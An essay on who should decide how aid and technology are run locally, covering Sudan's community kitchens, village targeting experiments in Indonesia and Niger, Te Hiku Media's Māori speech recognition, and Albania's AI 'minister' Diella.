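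Fifteen interviews cannot show how many volunteers resent this, but the seat numbers come from the charter itself. There may have been good reasons to favour the capital in 2023. A woman in Darfur who thinks a safe clinic should come before a kitchen can probably argue with her own neighbourhood's volunteers, but she has very little influence over the council that helps decide what donors will pay for. By June 2026, rivalries between the local rooms and their central platform were threatening their funding, according to Africa Intelligence's *Fractures within Emergency Response Rooms threaten humanitarian aid flows* (2026).

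Foreign money was also scarce. Sudan's UN response plan received less than 40 percent of the funding requested in 2025, down from 70 percent the year before, according to TRT World's *Three years on, Sudan’s community kitchens are collapsing under war and hunger*. The article reports that the charity Islamic Relief surveyed 844 volunteer-run kitchens, known as *takaya*, and found that 354 of them, or 42 percent, had closed over six months. Their main donors were Sudanese abroad, who were also supporting their own relatives. The cost of a meal had risen from about $4.70 to $11.05, so the same donation would buy fewer than half as many meals.

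The survey does not separate the Emergency Response Rooms' kitchens from those of other groups, but the rooms clearly ran short as well. A kitchen in eastern Khartoum that had fed about 400 families a day closed after the East Nile room cut its grants and other donors gave less, according to UA.News' *Dozens of charity kitchens in Khartoum close or cut operations*. In the south of the city, every charity kitchen had stopped by August 2026, after the army retook the area and outside grants ended. This left tens of thousands of families without the kitchens' meals, according to allAfrica's *'Takaya' Community Kitchen Closures Threaten 50,000 Families in Sudan Capital* (2026).

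The volunteers could decide what to cook and whom to feed first, but they had no control over whether there would be any food. A community's right to run its own relief is a reason for outsiders not to take it over, but not a reason to stop funding it. The kitchens also could not have met the whole need on their own. In September 2026, 19.5 million Sudanese faced crisis levels of food insecurity, according to allAfrica's *UN Agencies Warn Humanitarian System in Sudan 'Could Collapse'* (2026), and feeding so many people takes ships and convoys that no neighbourhood has. An outside agency could supply the grain and let the rooms decide where the kitchens go.

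### What "local" means in Myanmar

Since the coup of 2021, foreign agencies have been unable to work directly with communities in most of Myanmar, so national organisations deliver most of the aid. A study published in September 2026 on Devpolicy, an Australian blog on development, suggests that successful localisation requires more than this change in who does the work. In August and September 2023, the researchers held six interviews and 22 focus groups with 74 people from one national humanitarian organisation and its local partners.

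Senior leaders, who dealt with donors, talked about localisation much as reformers in Geneva do. They complained that they had no say over funding. A smaller partner said donors "are just asking us to sit at the table". But operational staff and the smaller partners more often used the word to mean that the people in a village or a slum should decide. One organisation met groups of slum residents every six months and adjusted its plans to what they said.

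In the best example, villagers in the Sagaing region saw smoke rising from a neighbouring village after fighting. Without any organisation's help, they cooked food and cut down trees to build temporary shelters for the people who had lost their homes. The leader who told the story called this localisation working well, but it would not add to the 9.5 percent because no international money was involved.

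Another participant compared communities that receive donor-driven projects to someone who wins the lottery and has nothing left a year or two later. The researchers conclude that national organisations can reproduce the hierarchy of the agencies they replace, especially if donors respond to risk by demanding more paperwork. They want those organisations to answer to the people they help.

All 74 participants in the study worked for aid organisations, so it shows only what staff believe communities want. Villagers might prefer prompt, competent help from a charity to more meetings. To find out, researchers would have to give some villages more control than others and compare the results, roughly as they have done in experiments elsewhere.

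### Local organisations' own use of AI

Paperwork is some of what keeps small organisations from getting money, and staff have started using AI tools to help with it. Parkinson (2026), in *AI could be a lever for localisation*, describes surveys of aid workers by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, where she works, and a partner organisation. In January 2026, daily use was highest in Kenya, Sudan and Bangladesh. Staff of local and national organisations often used the tools more than staff of international organisations in richer countries. An aid worker in Afghanistan said that at stressful moments AI had given his team confidence and relief as well as speed.

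People who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the country rankings should be read with some caution. But AI's appeal is easy to understand, because a five-person charity in Port Sudan that cannot afford a grant writer can now use it to produce a proposal in good English. This weakens one advantage of Jha's urban elite, though the charity still has to fill in the donor's template and promise what the donor wants to fund.

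The organisations are less prepared than their staff. Three-quarters of respondents used AI regularly in 2026, but fewer than one in ten worked somewhere that had integrated it widely, and Parkinson reports little progress on training or rules. Much of this use is therefore on individual initiative, which puts data at risk. If a volunteer pastes a list of displaced families into a commercial chatbot to tidy up a report, neither the charity nor the families will have agreed to it. Parkinson wants local organisations to help design the new systems, and argues that they have only a short time to do so before others make the decisions.

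## Village experiments: what local choice costs and gains

Since 2005 Indonesia's government has sometimes sent cash to about 19 million households during economic crises. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money in the first round went to households outside the poorest third, and that 47 percent of households in the poorest third got nothing. Some village leaders resigned rather than defend the lists of recipients to their neighbours, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. So the government had a practical reason to ask whether villagers would draw up better lists than its statisticians.

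Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with Indonesia's statistics bureau to compare three ways of choosing who would receive a one-time cash payment. They randomly assigned 640 neighbourhoods, of about 54 households each, to use a formula, a ranking by residents, or both. Each chosen household received about $3, slightly more than a labourer earns in a day.

### Three ways to make a list

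The formula was a *proxy means test*, which estimates how much a household consumes from facts an official can easily check. Most poor Indonesians work informally and have no payslips, but possessions such as motorbikes are hard to hide. The government used older surveys to work out, district by district, how well 49 such facts predicted consumption per person, including the type of roof, the number of children and the schooling of the household's head. Enumerators then recorded the same facts door to door, and a computer ranked the households. On average the formulas explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption. They could easily miss a family in a good house whose main earner had just fallen ill.

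In other neighbourhoods the residents ranked the households at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best-off. He held up two cards, each naming a household, asked which was better off, and put both on the string. He then added the other cards one at a time until every household had a place. The ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and 45 percent of households sent somebody. The government had already fixed how many households would get money, but nobody in the room knew the number.

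The combined method started with the same meeting. Enumerators then visited the households ranked poorest, 1.5 times as many as there were transfers, and the formula was used to choose which of them got the money.

### The price in Indonesia

A survey firm measured the consumption of a sample of households before anyone mentioned a cash transfer. Alatas and colleagues counted it as an error when a household consuming less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, received nothing, or when a household above that line received money.

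| | Formula | Residents' ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households listed or left out in error | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

Out of 1,000 households, the formula got about 300 wrong and the residents about 331. Both methods handed out the same number of transfers, so each transfer that went to the wrong household produced two errors, a poor household left out and a household above the line included. The 31 extra errors therefore amount to about 15 misdirected transfers, or less than one per neighbourhood. This small difference is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 fewer errors than the formula to 64 more.

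Most of the extra errors involved households near the line, and residents seem to have been at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger transfer of about $10 a month, the share of people in poverty fell from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the formula and to 32.0 percent with the residents' ranking. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

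A national formula produces scores that are comparable between neighbourhoods, so a ministry could use it to move transfers from a richer neighbourhood to a poorer one, whereas residents can only rank their own neighbours. The experiment mostly kept this advantage out of the comparison. Alatas and colleagues estimate that a formula used in this way would make about 60 fewer errors per 1,000 households than the residents, twice the gap they measured.

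The residents' ranking was clearly more popular than the formula, especially with neighbourhood heads. The heads had their own reasons to like it, since they received an average of 1.7 complaints under the ranking and 4.3 under the formula. The researchers surveyed ordinary households afterwards only in Central Java. Those households rated their satisfaction at 3.3 out of 4 under the ranking and 3.0 under the formula, and they wanted to add fewer households to the list (0.9 on average, compared with 1.5).

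The combined method had few advantages. It cost the most, made as many errors as the residents did on their own, and left households about as satisfied as the formula did. Perhaps people dislike being asked for a judgment that officials then correct.

### What residents meant by "poor"

The figure of 31 extra errors depends on defining the poor as the people who consume least. Residents apparently defined poverty differently. Before the experiment, the survey firm had asked households to rank some of their neighbours in private. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the formula's lists had a correlation of 0.51 with these rankings, and the meetings' lists had a correlation of 0.75. The meetings' lists also more closely matched people's own assessments of how poor they were.

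Residents ranked widows about 11 percentiles poorer than other households with the same consumption. They ranked large families as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person, presumably because a large family shares one roof and one stove. They also ranked relatives of local leaders as better off than their consumption suggested, perhaps because such people can count on help in a bad year. They ranked households that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, rather than penalizing them for that spending.

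Residents' private rankings predicted consumption even after Alatas and colleagues controlled for everything in the government's formula, so residents knew things about their neighbours that the government did not. This makes it less likely that they were trying to judge consumption and did it badly. Tiredness may explain some errors. The facilitators took the cards in random order, and meetings misplaced the last household about 6 percentage points more often than the first, though this difference could also be due to chance.

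So some of the 31 errors are ordinary mistakes, and others are disagreements about what poverty is. If a meeting puts a widow who lives on $2.10 a day ahead of a young couple who live on $1.90 each, that counts as two errors against the survey, though the residents may think they made none. The couple still eat less than the widow and could reasonably complain. But the experiment cannot show that their complaint is right, because it assumed the government's definition of poverty.

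### Elite capture and higher stakes

Critics of local choice often fear *elite capture*, in which powerful locals take what was meant for others. To test for it, Alatas and colleagues limited half the meetings to at most seven people picked by the neighbourhood head. These small meetings made about as many errors as the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get money when residents did the ranking than when the formula did.

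Few leaders would risk their reputation for $3, however. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes most of the original researchers, reports two tests with much more money involved. In the first, 100 villages chose who would receive almost $1,000 over six years, while a formula chose in 200 others. The 100 villages started from a government list but could add and remove names. The households they chose consumed about 10 percent more than those the formula chose, compared with about 6 percent more in the original experiment. Residents and village heads were again more satisfied with the village process, although this time residents did not want fewer changes to the list.

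The second test was a national programme in which Indonesia let village governments choose who received aid during the pandemic, without outside facilitators. By November 2020, more than 8 million households had received about $150 each. Sumarto and colleagues found that the households the villages chose consumed about 13 percent more than those a formula would have picked. But the simulated formula used data from March 2020, while the government's last full survey of the poor dated from 2015, so a real formula would probably have done worse. Nobody measured satisfaction with the national programme.

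In *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), several of the same economists found that relatives of people in formal leadership positions got more than their share of the benefits from some Indonesian programmes. They estimated that ending this completely would increase the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1 percent. Such elite capture did much less harm in these villages than the general difficulty of identifying the poor.

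### Niger, where people preferred the formulas

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment in 318 villages in Niger as part of a national programme that paid about $20 a month for two years. One group of villages used a proxy means test and another used a formula designed to find households short of food. In the third group, each village's assembly chose three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of other men and women. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the three rankings.

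The proxy means test was better than the committees at finding households with low consumption. Of the households it selected, 93 percent were below the national poverty line, compared with 85 percent of those the committees selected. But 85 percent of all households in the study were below that line, so on this measure the committees did no better than random selection. Their choices were not random, though, because they tended to pick households with fewer animals and less stored food. The committees and the test matched neighbours' opinions of who was poor about equally well, whereas in Indonesia residents had done this much better than the formula.

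Villagers in Niger, unlike those in Indonesia, did not prefer local choice. Most were content with whichever method their village had, and 83 percent wanted the programme to use it again. But people who had received nothing were 7 percent more likely to want the proxy means test repeated than the committees, and 11 percent more likely to want the food formula repeated. In the journal version, Premand and Schnitzer (2021) conclude that non-recipients found both formulas more legitimate. Non-recipients' opinions deserve more weight here, because almost anyone will approve of a method that gave them money.

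They had some reason to distrust the committees. Nearly half of those surveyed thought committee members might try to benefit themselves. In the leaders' committee, members' households were 14 percentage points more likely to make the list than equally poor households, and in the mixed committee they were 20 points more likely. The women's committee showed no significant favouritism. Averaging the three rankings cut members' overall advantage to about 8 points. It also helped households that few people knew, which single committees often left out.

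The difference between the two countries is hard to explain. The amount at stake doesn't seem to be the reason, because although Niger's committee members could gain about $480 each and the first Indonesian experiment offered only $3, Indonesians still preferred the village process when almost $1,000 was at stake. Niger relied on committees, while many Indonesian meetings were open to everyone, but that doesn't seem to explain it either, since Indonesians were just as satisfied when only a few invited leaders attended. Premand and Schnitzer suggest that trust within communities, how widespread poverty is and how officials explain each method may matter. They also point out that the choice of method mattered less than the budget. The programme could pay only about half as many households as were poor, so even a perfect list would have left out nearly half of the poor households.

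### Phone records as a poverty test

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people, but it had no complete register of households and could not easily send out survey workers during the pandemic. Researchers surveyed a sample of phone users, trained a machine-learning algorithm to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty, and applied it to people who had registered for help. This became the best-known early case of using AI to decide who gets aid.

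Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, simulated how well different methods would reach the poorest 29 percent of people, the share of registrants the programme could afford to pay. The method based on phone data wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. For example, if a geographic method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss about 40 to 48. But the phone method left out 9 to 35 percent more people than methods based on a full household register, which Togo did not have.

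In 2023 Aiken and other colleagues reported on an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, where phone records identified the poorest households almost as accurately as survey measures of wealth or consumption. The programme had chosen those households partly through villagers' own rankings, so the algorithm was partly learning to reproduce the villagers' judgment. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data* simulated using a wealth map to direct an Indonesian programme for the poorest 14 percent. The simulation compared regencies, which are large administrative districts, so even a perfect map at that scale could not distinguish a poor household from a richer one next door.

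These tests measure accuracy, so they do not show whether residents would accept the results. A woman who thinks a village meeting has misjudged her can argue with people who know her, but she can hardly dispute an estimate of her income based on her phone calls. An ordinary proxy means test has a milder form of the same problem. Governments often keep the formula secret, but it uses things she can see for herself, such as her thatch roof.

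### A vote instead of a meeting

Choosing what to build, as the town council in the water example had to do, is a broader task than choosing who gets cash. Olken (2010) studied this kind of choice in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*. A World Bank programme was paying for roads, sanitation and water projects in Indonesian villages, where representatives normally chose the projects at meetings. Olken randomly assigned 49 villages either to keep the meetings or to hold a direct vote. In the villages that held a vote, about 80 percent of people took part, roughly 20 times the usual attendance at a meeting.

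*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, the trial's public record in the AEA RCT Registry, reports much higher satisfaction in the villages that voted. People there also knew more about the project, expected to benefit more from it and were more willing to contribute to it. Voting had much less effect on the projects themselves, though there was some evidence that the projects women chose went to poorer areas.

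The result of Olken's trial is some of the best evidence that people value having a say in a decision apart from what they get out of it. It fits the idea that citizens are joint authors of what they vote for. But a cynical agency could use the same effect to gain goodwill by holding a vote on three nearly identical pipe routes. The villagers in the trial had a real choice, though a satisfaction survey would not reliably distinguish their vote from the agency's.

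The result also appears to conflict with the cash transfer experiment, but the two trials made different comparisons. In the cash experiment, 48 percent of households attended the open meetings and 18 percent attended the invited ones, yet satisfaction was about the same. Alatas and colleagues inferred that attending in person mattered less than the list itself, or than knowing that the decision was local. Their experiment mainly varied local control, with a government formula as the alternative. Olken compared a vote with decisions by the village's own representatives, so both of his groups had local control. People may care about both taking part and local control, and notice most whichever one they lack.

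### Money and facilitators in Sierra Leone

In 2012 the economists Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel published a trial of a more ambitious idea, that outsiders can use aid to make a village's government more democratic. It covered 236 villages in Sierra Leone a few years after the civil war. Chiefs and older men made most public decisions there, and women and young people had little influence. Half of the villages, chosen by lottery, joined a programme called GoBifo, which means "move forward" in Krio. Each got nearly $5,000 in grants, about $100 per household, and could choose how to spend the money. Facilitators spent months helping each village set up a development committee and draw up a plan, and pressed for women and young people to take part.

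The funding gave GoBifo villages more and better local facilities and more market activity, as its donors had hoped. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel combined many measures into an index, and the villages gained about 0.3 standard deviations on it, a respectable effect for a programme of this size.

The GoBifo programme had almost no effect on how villages governed themselves. Because people might tell interviewers what they wanted to hear, the researchers watched villages make real decisions after the programme ended. For example, they offered every village vouchers for building materials that it could use only if it raised some money of its own, and GoBifo villages were no better at doing so than the others. Women and young people also had no more say in village decisions. The researchers had written down which outcomes they would examine before seeing the results. They showed that without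 such a plan, someone could have picked a few outcomes out of hundreds and reported that the programme had transformed village politics, or damaged it.

They returned with Maarten Voors 11 years after the programme began. The gains in public goods and market activity had lasted, which is unusual for small aid projects. This time they also found modest improvements in local institutions. They had asked experts to forecast the results, and the forecasts from Sierra Leonean policymakers were too optimistic.

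In the follow-up, villages competed for new infrastructure grants by proposing projects. In some villages, the researchers used a short test to find residents who could manage a project well, and encouraged the chief to give one of them the proposal to prepare. This produced better proposals than leaving the matter to the chief, and helped more than years of GoBifo facilitation had. Outsiders could have improved the results cheaply by pointing out a capable person already in the village, instead of spending a great deal trying to change who had a voice. That approach leaves the decision with the community's own authorities. But the chief remains as powerful as before, so it does little for a young woman who objects to being ruled by him.

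The comparison villages received neither grants nor facilitators, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the facilitation or show whether villagers spent the money better than an outside agency would have. The trial did not test Mill's argument from struggle, so the weak effect on institutions does not confirm it.

### From prices to entitlements

If the case for local choice depends on its results, trials like these can almost settle whether a particular programme should use it. A ministry that cares only about consumption should probably use a formula in Niger. In Indonesia, a ministry would have to decide whether fewer complaints and lower costs were worth about 15 misdirected transfers per 1,000 households. The loss from a mistake also depends on the size of the transfer. A wrongly excluded family lost a day's wage in the first experiment and almost $1,000 in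 the later one.

The same figures are also useful to someone who thinks that communities are entitled to decide even when they do worse, because they measure a loss that would otherwise be a vague worry about incompetent villagers. In Indonesia that loss was small. The trials cannot settle how large a loss self-rule can justify, and philosophers disagree about it, but few would consider 15 transfers of $3 too large.

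Satisfaction also doesn't show who is entitled to decide. If people were entitled to decide only where they enjoyed deciding, villagers in Indonesia would have the right to choose recipients and villagers in Niger would not. A patient who would rather let her sister choose the surgeon still has the right to choose.

The trials also tested only limited local control. In the cash experiments, the government had fixed the amount of money, the number of recipients and the rule that it should go to the poor. Villagers could not decide at a meeting to share the money equally or spend it on a pump. The government had a reasonable claim to set those terms, since a national programme belongs to a larger community that includes the village. But the loss from letting villages decide more could be much larger or much smaller than the loss the researchers measured.

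In each of these trials, a lottery determined how much say each village would have. If Niger had instead let each village choose its method, and most had voted for the formula because they distrusted their own committees, the ministry would have been helping at their request. By imposing the same formula, the ministry would have replaced the villages' decision with its own, even if the same families had received the same money.

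## Māori speech recognition and Albania's AI minister

The villages in Niger's trial could not choose between a formula and committees of their neighbours. Te Hiku Media and Albania's government each had a similar choice about AI systems, and they chose differently from each other. Te Hiku, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition software for te reo Māori, the Māori language, instead of supplying its recordings to outside technology companies and letting them develop it. Albania's government announced in 2025 that an AI system called Diella would take over awarding public contracts, a job the country's institutions did badly, and gave it the title of minister.

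### Te Hiku's recordings and its terms for sharing them

The station Te Hiku belongs collectively to five tribes of the Far North, according to a media release from RNZ, New Zealand's national public broadcaster. The station has archived its broadcasts since 1990. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku turned this archive into software. All seven authors work at the station.

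A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts, and few transcripts of spoken Māori existed. So in 2018 Te Hiku ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, that asked people to read sentences aloud on a website. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. The training data later grew from roughly 400 hours to 5,000. Te Hiku's language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it is added to the training data, and they can keep out knowledge that is not meant for everybody.

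Te Hiku accepted plenty of outside help. Its first model ran on software from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and later ones ran on software from the chipmaker Nvidia. A government science fund is paying for seven years of the work, starting in 2020. This is all help on request, since Te Hiku could use the software without giving anyone its recordings. Te Hiku depends more on outsiders for funding than for software, because the grant runs out around 2027 and Te Hiku cannot renew it alone.

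Te Hiku's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. It permits use by organisations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. A foreign company could in principle qualify, but Te Hiku decides who does. The project in the RNZ release more specifically bars anyone from rebroadcasting or reusing the recordings in any form the parties have not agreed to.

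### Accuracy

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its *word error rate*, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Leoni and colleagues report that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 percent on test recordings Te Hiku had selected. Lee's Nvidia blog post, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, gives an accuracy of 92 percent, which would be an error rate of about 8 percent if measured the same way.

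Most published figures for general models come from another test, FLEURS, in which volunteers read prepared sentences aloud in about a hundred languages. ElevenLabs, which sells the transcription system Scribe, has published Māori results for Scribe and three competitors. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* adds a result for a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available model, that had been trained further on the Māori part of FLEURS.

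| System | Test recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's model | Te Hiku's own | 10% |
| Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 15.6% |
| Whisper small, with extra Māori training | FLEURS | 30.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS | 36.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2 | FLEURS | 42.3% |
| Deepgram Nova 2 | FLEURS | 99.9% |

Te Hiku's model has the lowest error rate, but some tests used radio interviews and others used prepared sentences, and both Te Hiku and ElevenLabs tested their own product. The general models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better. The two Whisper results are easier to compare because they come from the same test. The small version, with only a little Māori training, made fewer errors than a much larger version without it, so Te Hiku's thousands of hours of recordings would probably have improved the companies' models a great deal.

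Ordinary conversation is harder for these systems, partly because many speakers switch between languages. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews that mixed English, Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. The best configuration had an overall error rate of 12.1 percent, but some configurations often failed even to detect the non-English passages. A low overall error rate on such recordings does not show that the software handled the Māori well.

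### A fault the error rate missed

In the Far North, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, the word for "listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Te Hiku's earlier models spelled such words correctly. Its engineers then trained a new version to fix a different problem, which was that the software lost text when a second person started speaking. The new version handled this better and had a lower error rate, but it sometimes wrote *whakamua*, which means "forward", as *haka mua*, two words that make no sense together.

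Each mistake of this kind counts as two errors, one wrong word and one extra word. If an update breaks ten words this way and recovers thirty that the old version lost, the total falls by ten errors. The update looks better, even though it now garbles the speech of people in Kaitāia.

The language specialists would not approve the release. They were willing to accept another new fault, confusing *ko* with *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical with either word. The team suspected that the trouble with "wh" came from 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, since English usually writes an "h" sound with an "h". The team solved the problem by adding about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori campaign, which had many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switch between languages.

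A foreign company could have done the same, but its engineers would have had to notice the fault and then decide that it mattered more than the score. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, complained in RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) that global technology companies still lagged in Māori pronunciation. His complaint is instrumental, and a company could answer it by hiring good speakers. Deciding which faults to tolerate is different, because engineers and speakers could disagree without either being mistaken. Residents and economists in Indonesia disagreed in much the same way about who was poor.

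### The case for control

Te Hiku's policy is an example of *Indigenous data sovereignty*, the claim that an Indigenous people should govern how others collect and use data from or about its members. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a similar right to control one's cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Marcucci and Verhulst make a similar argument for communities generally in *Advancing Agency*. They call it *agency asymmetry* when people have no meaningful role in shaping the data and AI systems used in decisions about their lives.

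One reason for the claim is that a language is a shared possession, so a woman who sells a recording of her grandmother's stories is selling something that other people helped to make. This reason does not by itself explain why Te Hiku should control the recordings, because English is a shared possession too, and hardly anyone thinks that English speakers may collectively withhold it from Google.

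The history of te reo Māori explains more. The language declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, and Leoni and colleagues describe more than 150 years of deliberate attempts to assimilate Māori and remove their language. This is partly why recordings of native speakers are scarce. A company that trained on them could end up selling the language back to the grandchildren of people who had been punished for speaking it. But New Zealand's schools punished them, not software companies, and Te Hiku accepts money from the state, so the history is a better reason for setting terms than for refusing all dealings with outsiders.

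The practical argument about terms of access is stronger, and it would hold even if a company's software were excellent. Te Hiku can refuse a company today and still make an agreement next year, but if it hands the recordings over, it may have no way to get them back or remove them from a model already trained on them.

Some choices would remain even if every system worked perfectly. Te Hiku wants its tools to give learners a model of native speech, and learners tend to copy what they hear. One such tool, Arero, assesses pronunciation. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared Arero's scores with trained markers' judgments of short formal introductions by 304 people. Whoever builds a tool like this has to decide whose speech counts as correct, just as someone has to decide which district gets piped water first.

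### What learners may lose

A student who wants captions for a Māori news programme may care little who controls the recordings. At Whisper's error rate on FLEURS, she would have to correct more than a third of the words. Her phone might have had usable captions years earlier if Te Hiku had given its recordings to the large companies, and nobody asked her whether she would rather wait.

Te Hiku's supporters can reply that its own software is at least as accurate as the general models, so she did not wait for something worse. The published figures make this plausible but do not prove it. But a good transcription tool on Te Hiku's platform does not fix the maps or voice assistants that most people use. The loss is therefore mostly of convenience and reach, which still matter for a language with few speakers.

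Te Hiku can keep control of its model and still let others use it. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) announced a trial of Te Hiku's transcription on the university's archive of Māori and Pacific sound, partly to see how well it handled other dialects and songs. Te Hiku could also license its model to a phone maker and insist that the phone recognise *hakarongo*. If Te Hiku rejected even a fair agreement of that kind, learners would have a stronger complaint.

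Te Hiku also cannot stop a company from finding its own speakers. Scoop's *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia* reports that Isentia, a media-monitoring firm, launched speech recognition that included te reo Māori with the help of Māori staff. This limits both what learners lose through Te Hiku's refusal and what the refusal can protect.

### Who may decide for all speakers

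Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but people speak Māori throughout New Zealand, in different dialects. The fault with "wh" affected Te Hiku's own region, and its staff insisted on fixing it because they were responsible to the tribes there. A speaker from the other end of the country has no comparable assurance that faults affecting her dialect will be fixed. Te Hiku tries to include speakers from different tribes in its training data, but she cannot remove its managers if it stops.

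The speakers of a language are also a different kind of community from a town, because they have no council that can decide for all of them. For Māori, the nearest equivalent is Te Mātāwai, a statutory body created in 2016. Most of its members come from tribes and Māori language organisations. Even Te Mātāwai would struggle to justify a rule against any Māori speaker reading sentences for Google.

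Te Hiku needs a much narrower authority than that. It decides how its own archive and software are used, while another tribe remains free to record its own elders and give the recordings to anyone it likes. But Te Hiku holds an unusually large collection, so its decisions affect people who had no part in them. The larger its share of the available recordings, the more it ought to consult other tribes about its terms.

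The people in the recordings have claims as well. Someone interviewed on the radio in 1992 agreed to a broadcast and could not have foreseen that her voice would be used to train software. Te Hiku's local ties make it more likely than an overseas company to ask her family, but those ties do not amount to her consent. Most of the evidence about how Te Hiku uses its authority also comes from Te Hiku itself, which describes two or three data and language specialists with a decisive say over releases and does not mention a vote by the tribes' members.

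### Albania's virtual minister

When an Albanian ministry wants to build a road or buy computers, it is supposed to publish its requirements and choose the cheapest bid that meets them. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) explains how easily this goes wrong. For example, officials can write requirements that only one company meets, or somebody can threaten the people who judge the bids. Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that AI would take all decisions on tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

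Diella, whose name means "sun", had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's figures of 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents issued with Diella's digital seal. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget.

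Rama has described Diella's role in procurement inconsistently. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him saying that the government does not delegate final decisions to Diella and uses it to process data quickly. A year after the announcement, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and those responsible had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Charter 97 (2026) carries a report that analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella in December 2025 with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see how Diella could have done so before anyone had written its specifications. In November 2026 Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

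Albania's application to join the European Union helps explain the project. Rama won the 2025 election on a promise of full membership by 2030. The Union requires progress against corruption, and the European Commission's annual reports repeatedly criticise Albanian procurement. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* argues that an AI minister offered a technological shortcut that avoided deeper reform. Accession gave the government a reason to produce something that would impress officials in Brussels, whether or not it was what Albanians most wanted from their procurement offices. The Union did not ask for Diella, however, so this is not quite a case of conditional help.

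### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The decrees that appointed the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), the opposition Democratic Party argued that the president could not create such a post by decree and that only parliament could do so. It also argued that only real people could hold government office, because an algorithm could not answer to citizens.

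On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed the challenge brought by 39 members of parliament. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the reasons the court published a month later. The provisions concerned Rama individually and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. The members also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

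In the court's view, Diella is a data-processing platform that has no legal personality and is not a member of the cabinet. The court added that software cannot create public powers or take over those the law gives to an official, and that the official remains responsible for whatever is done with the software's help. It also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

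The ruling falls short of a victory for Rama because it leaves Diella with a title but no authority. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Because the court dismissed the case, it also did not order the government to adopt any of the safeguards it had listed.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest, accusing them of rigging the agency's tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. 24 ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that in August 2025 men in a car with a police siren allegedly seized the owner of a competing technology company. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him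 unless he withdrew complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

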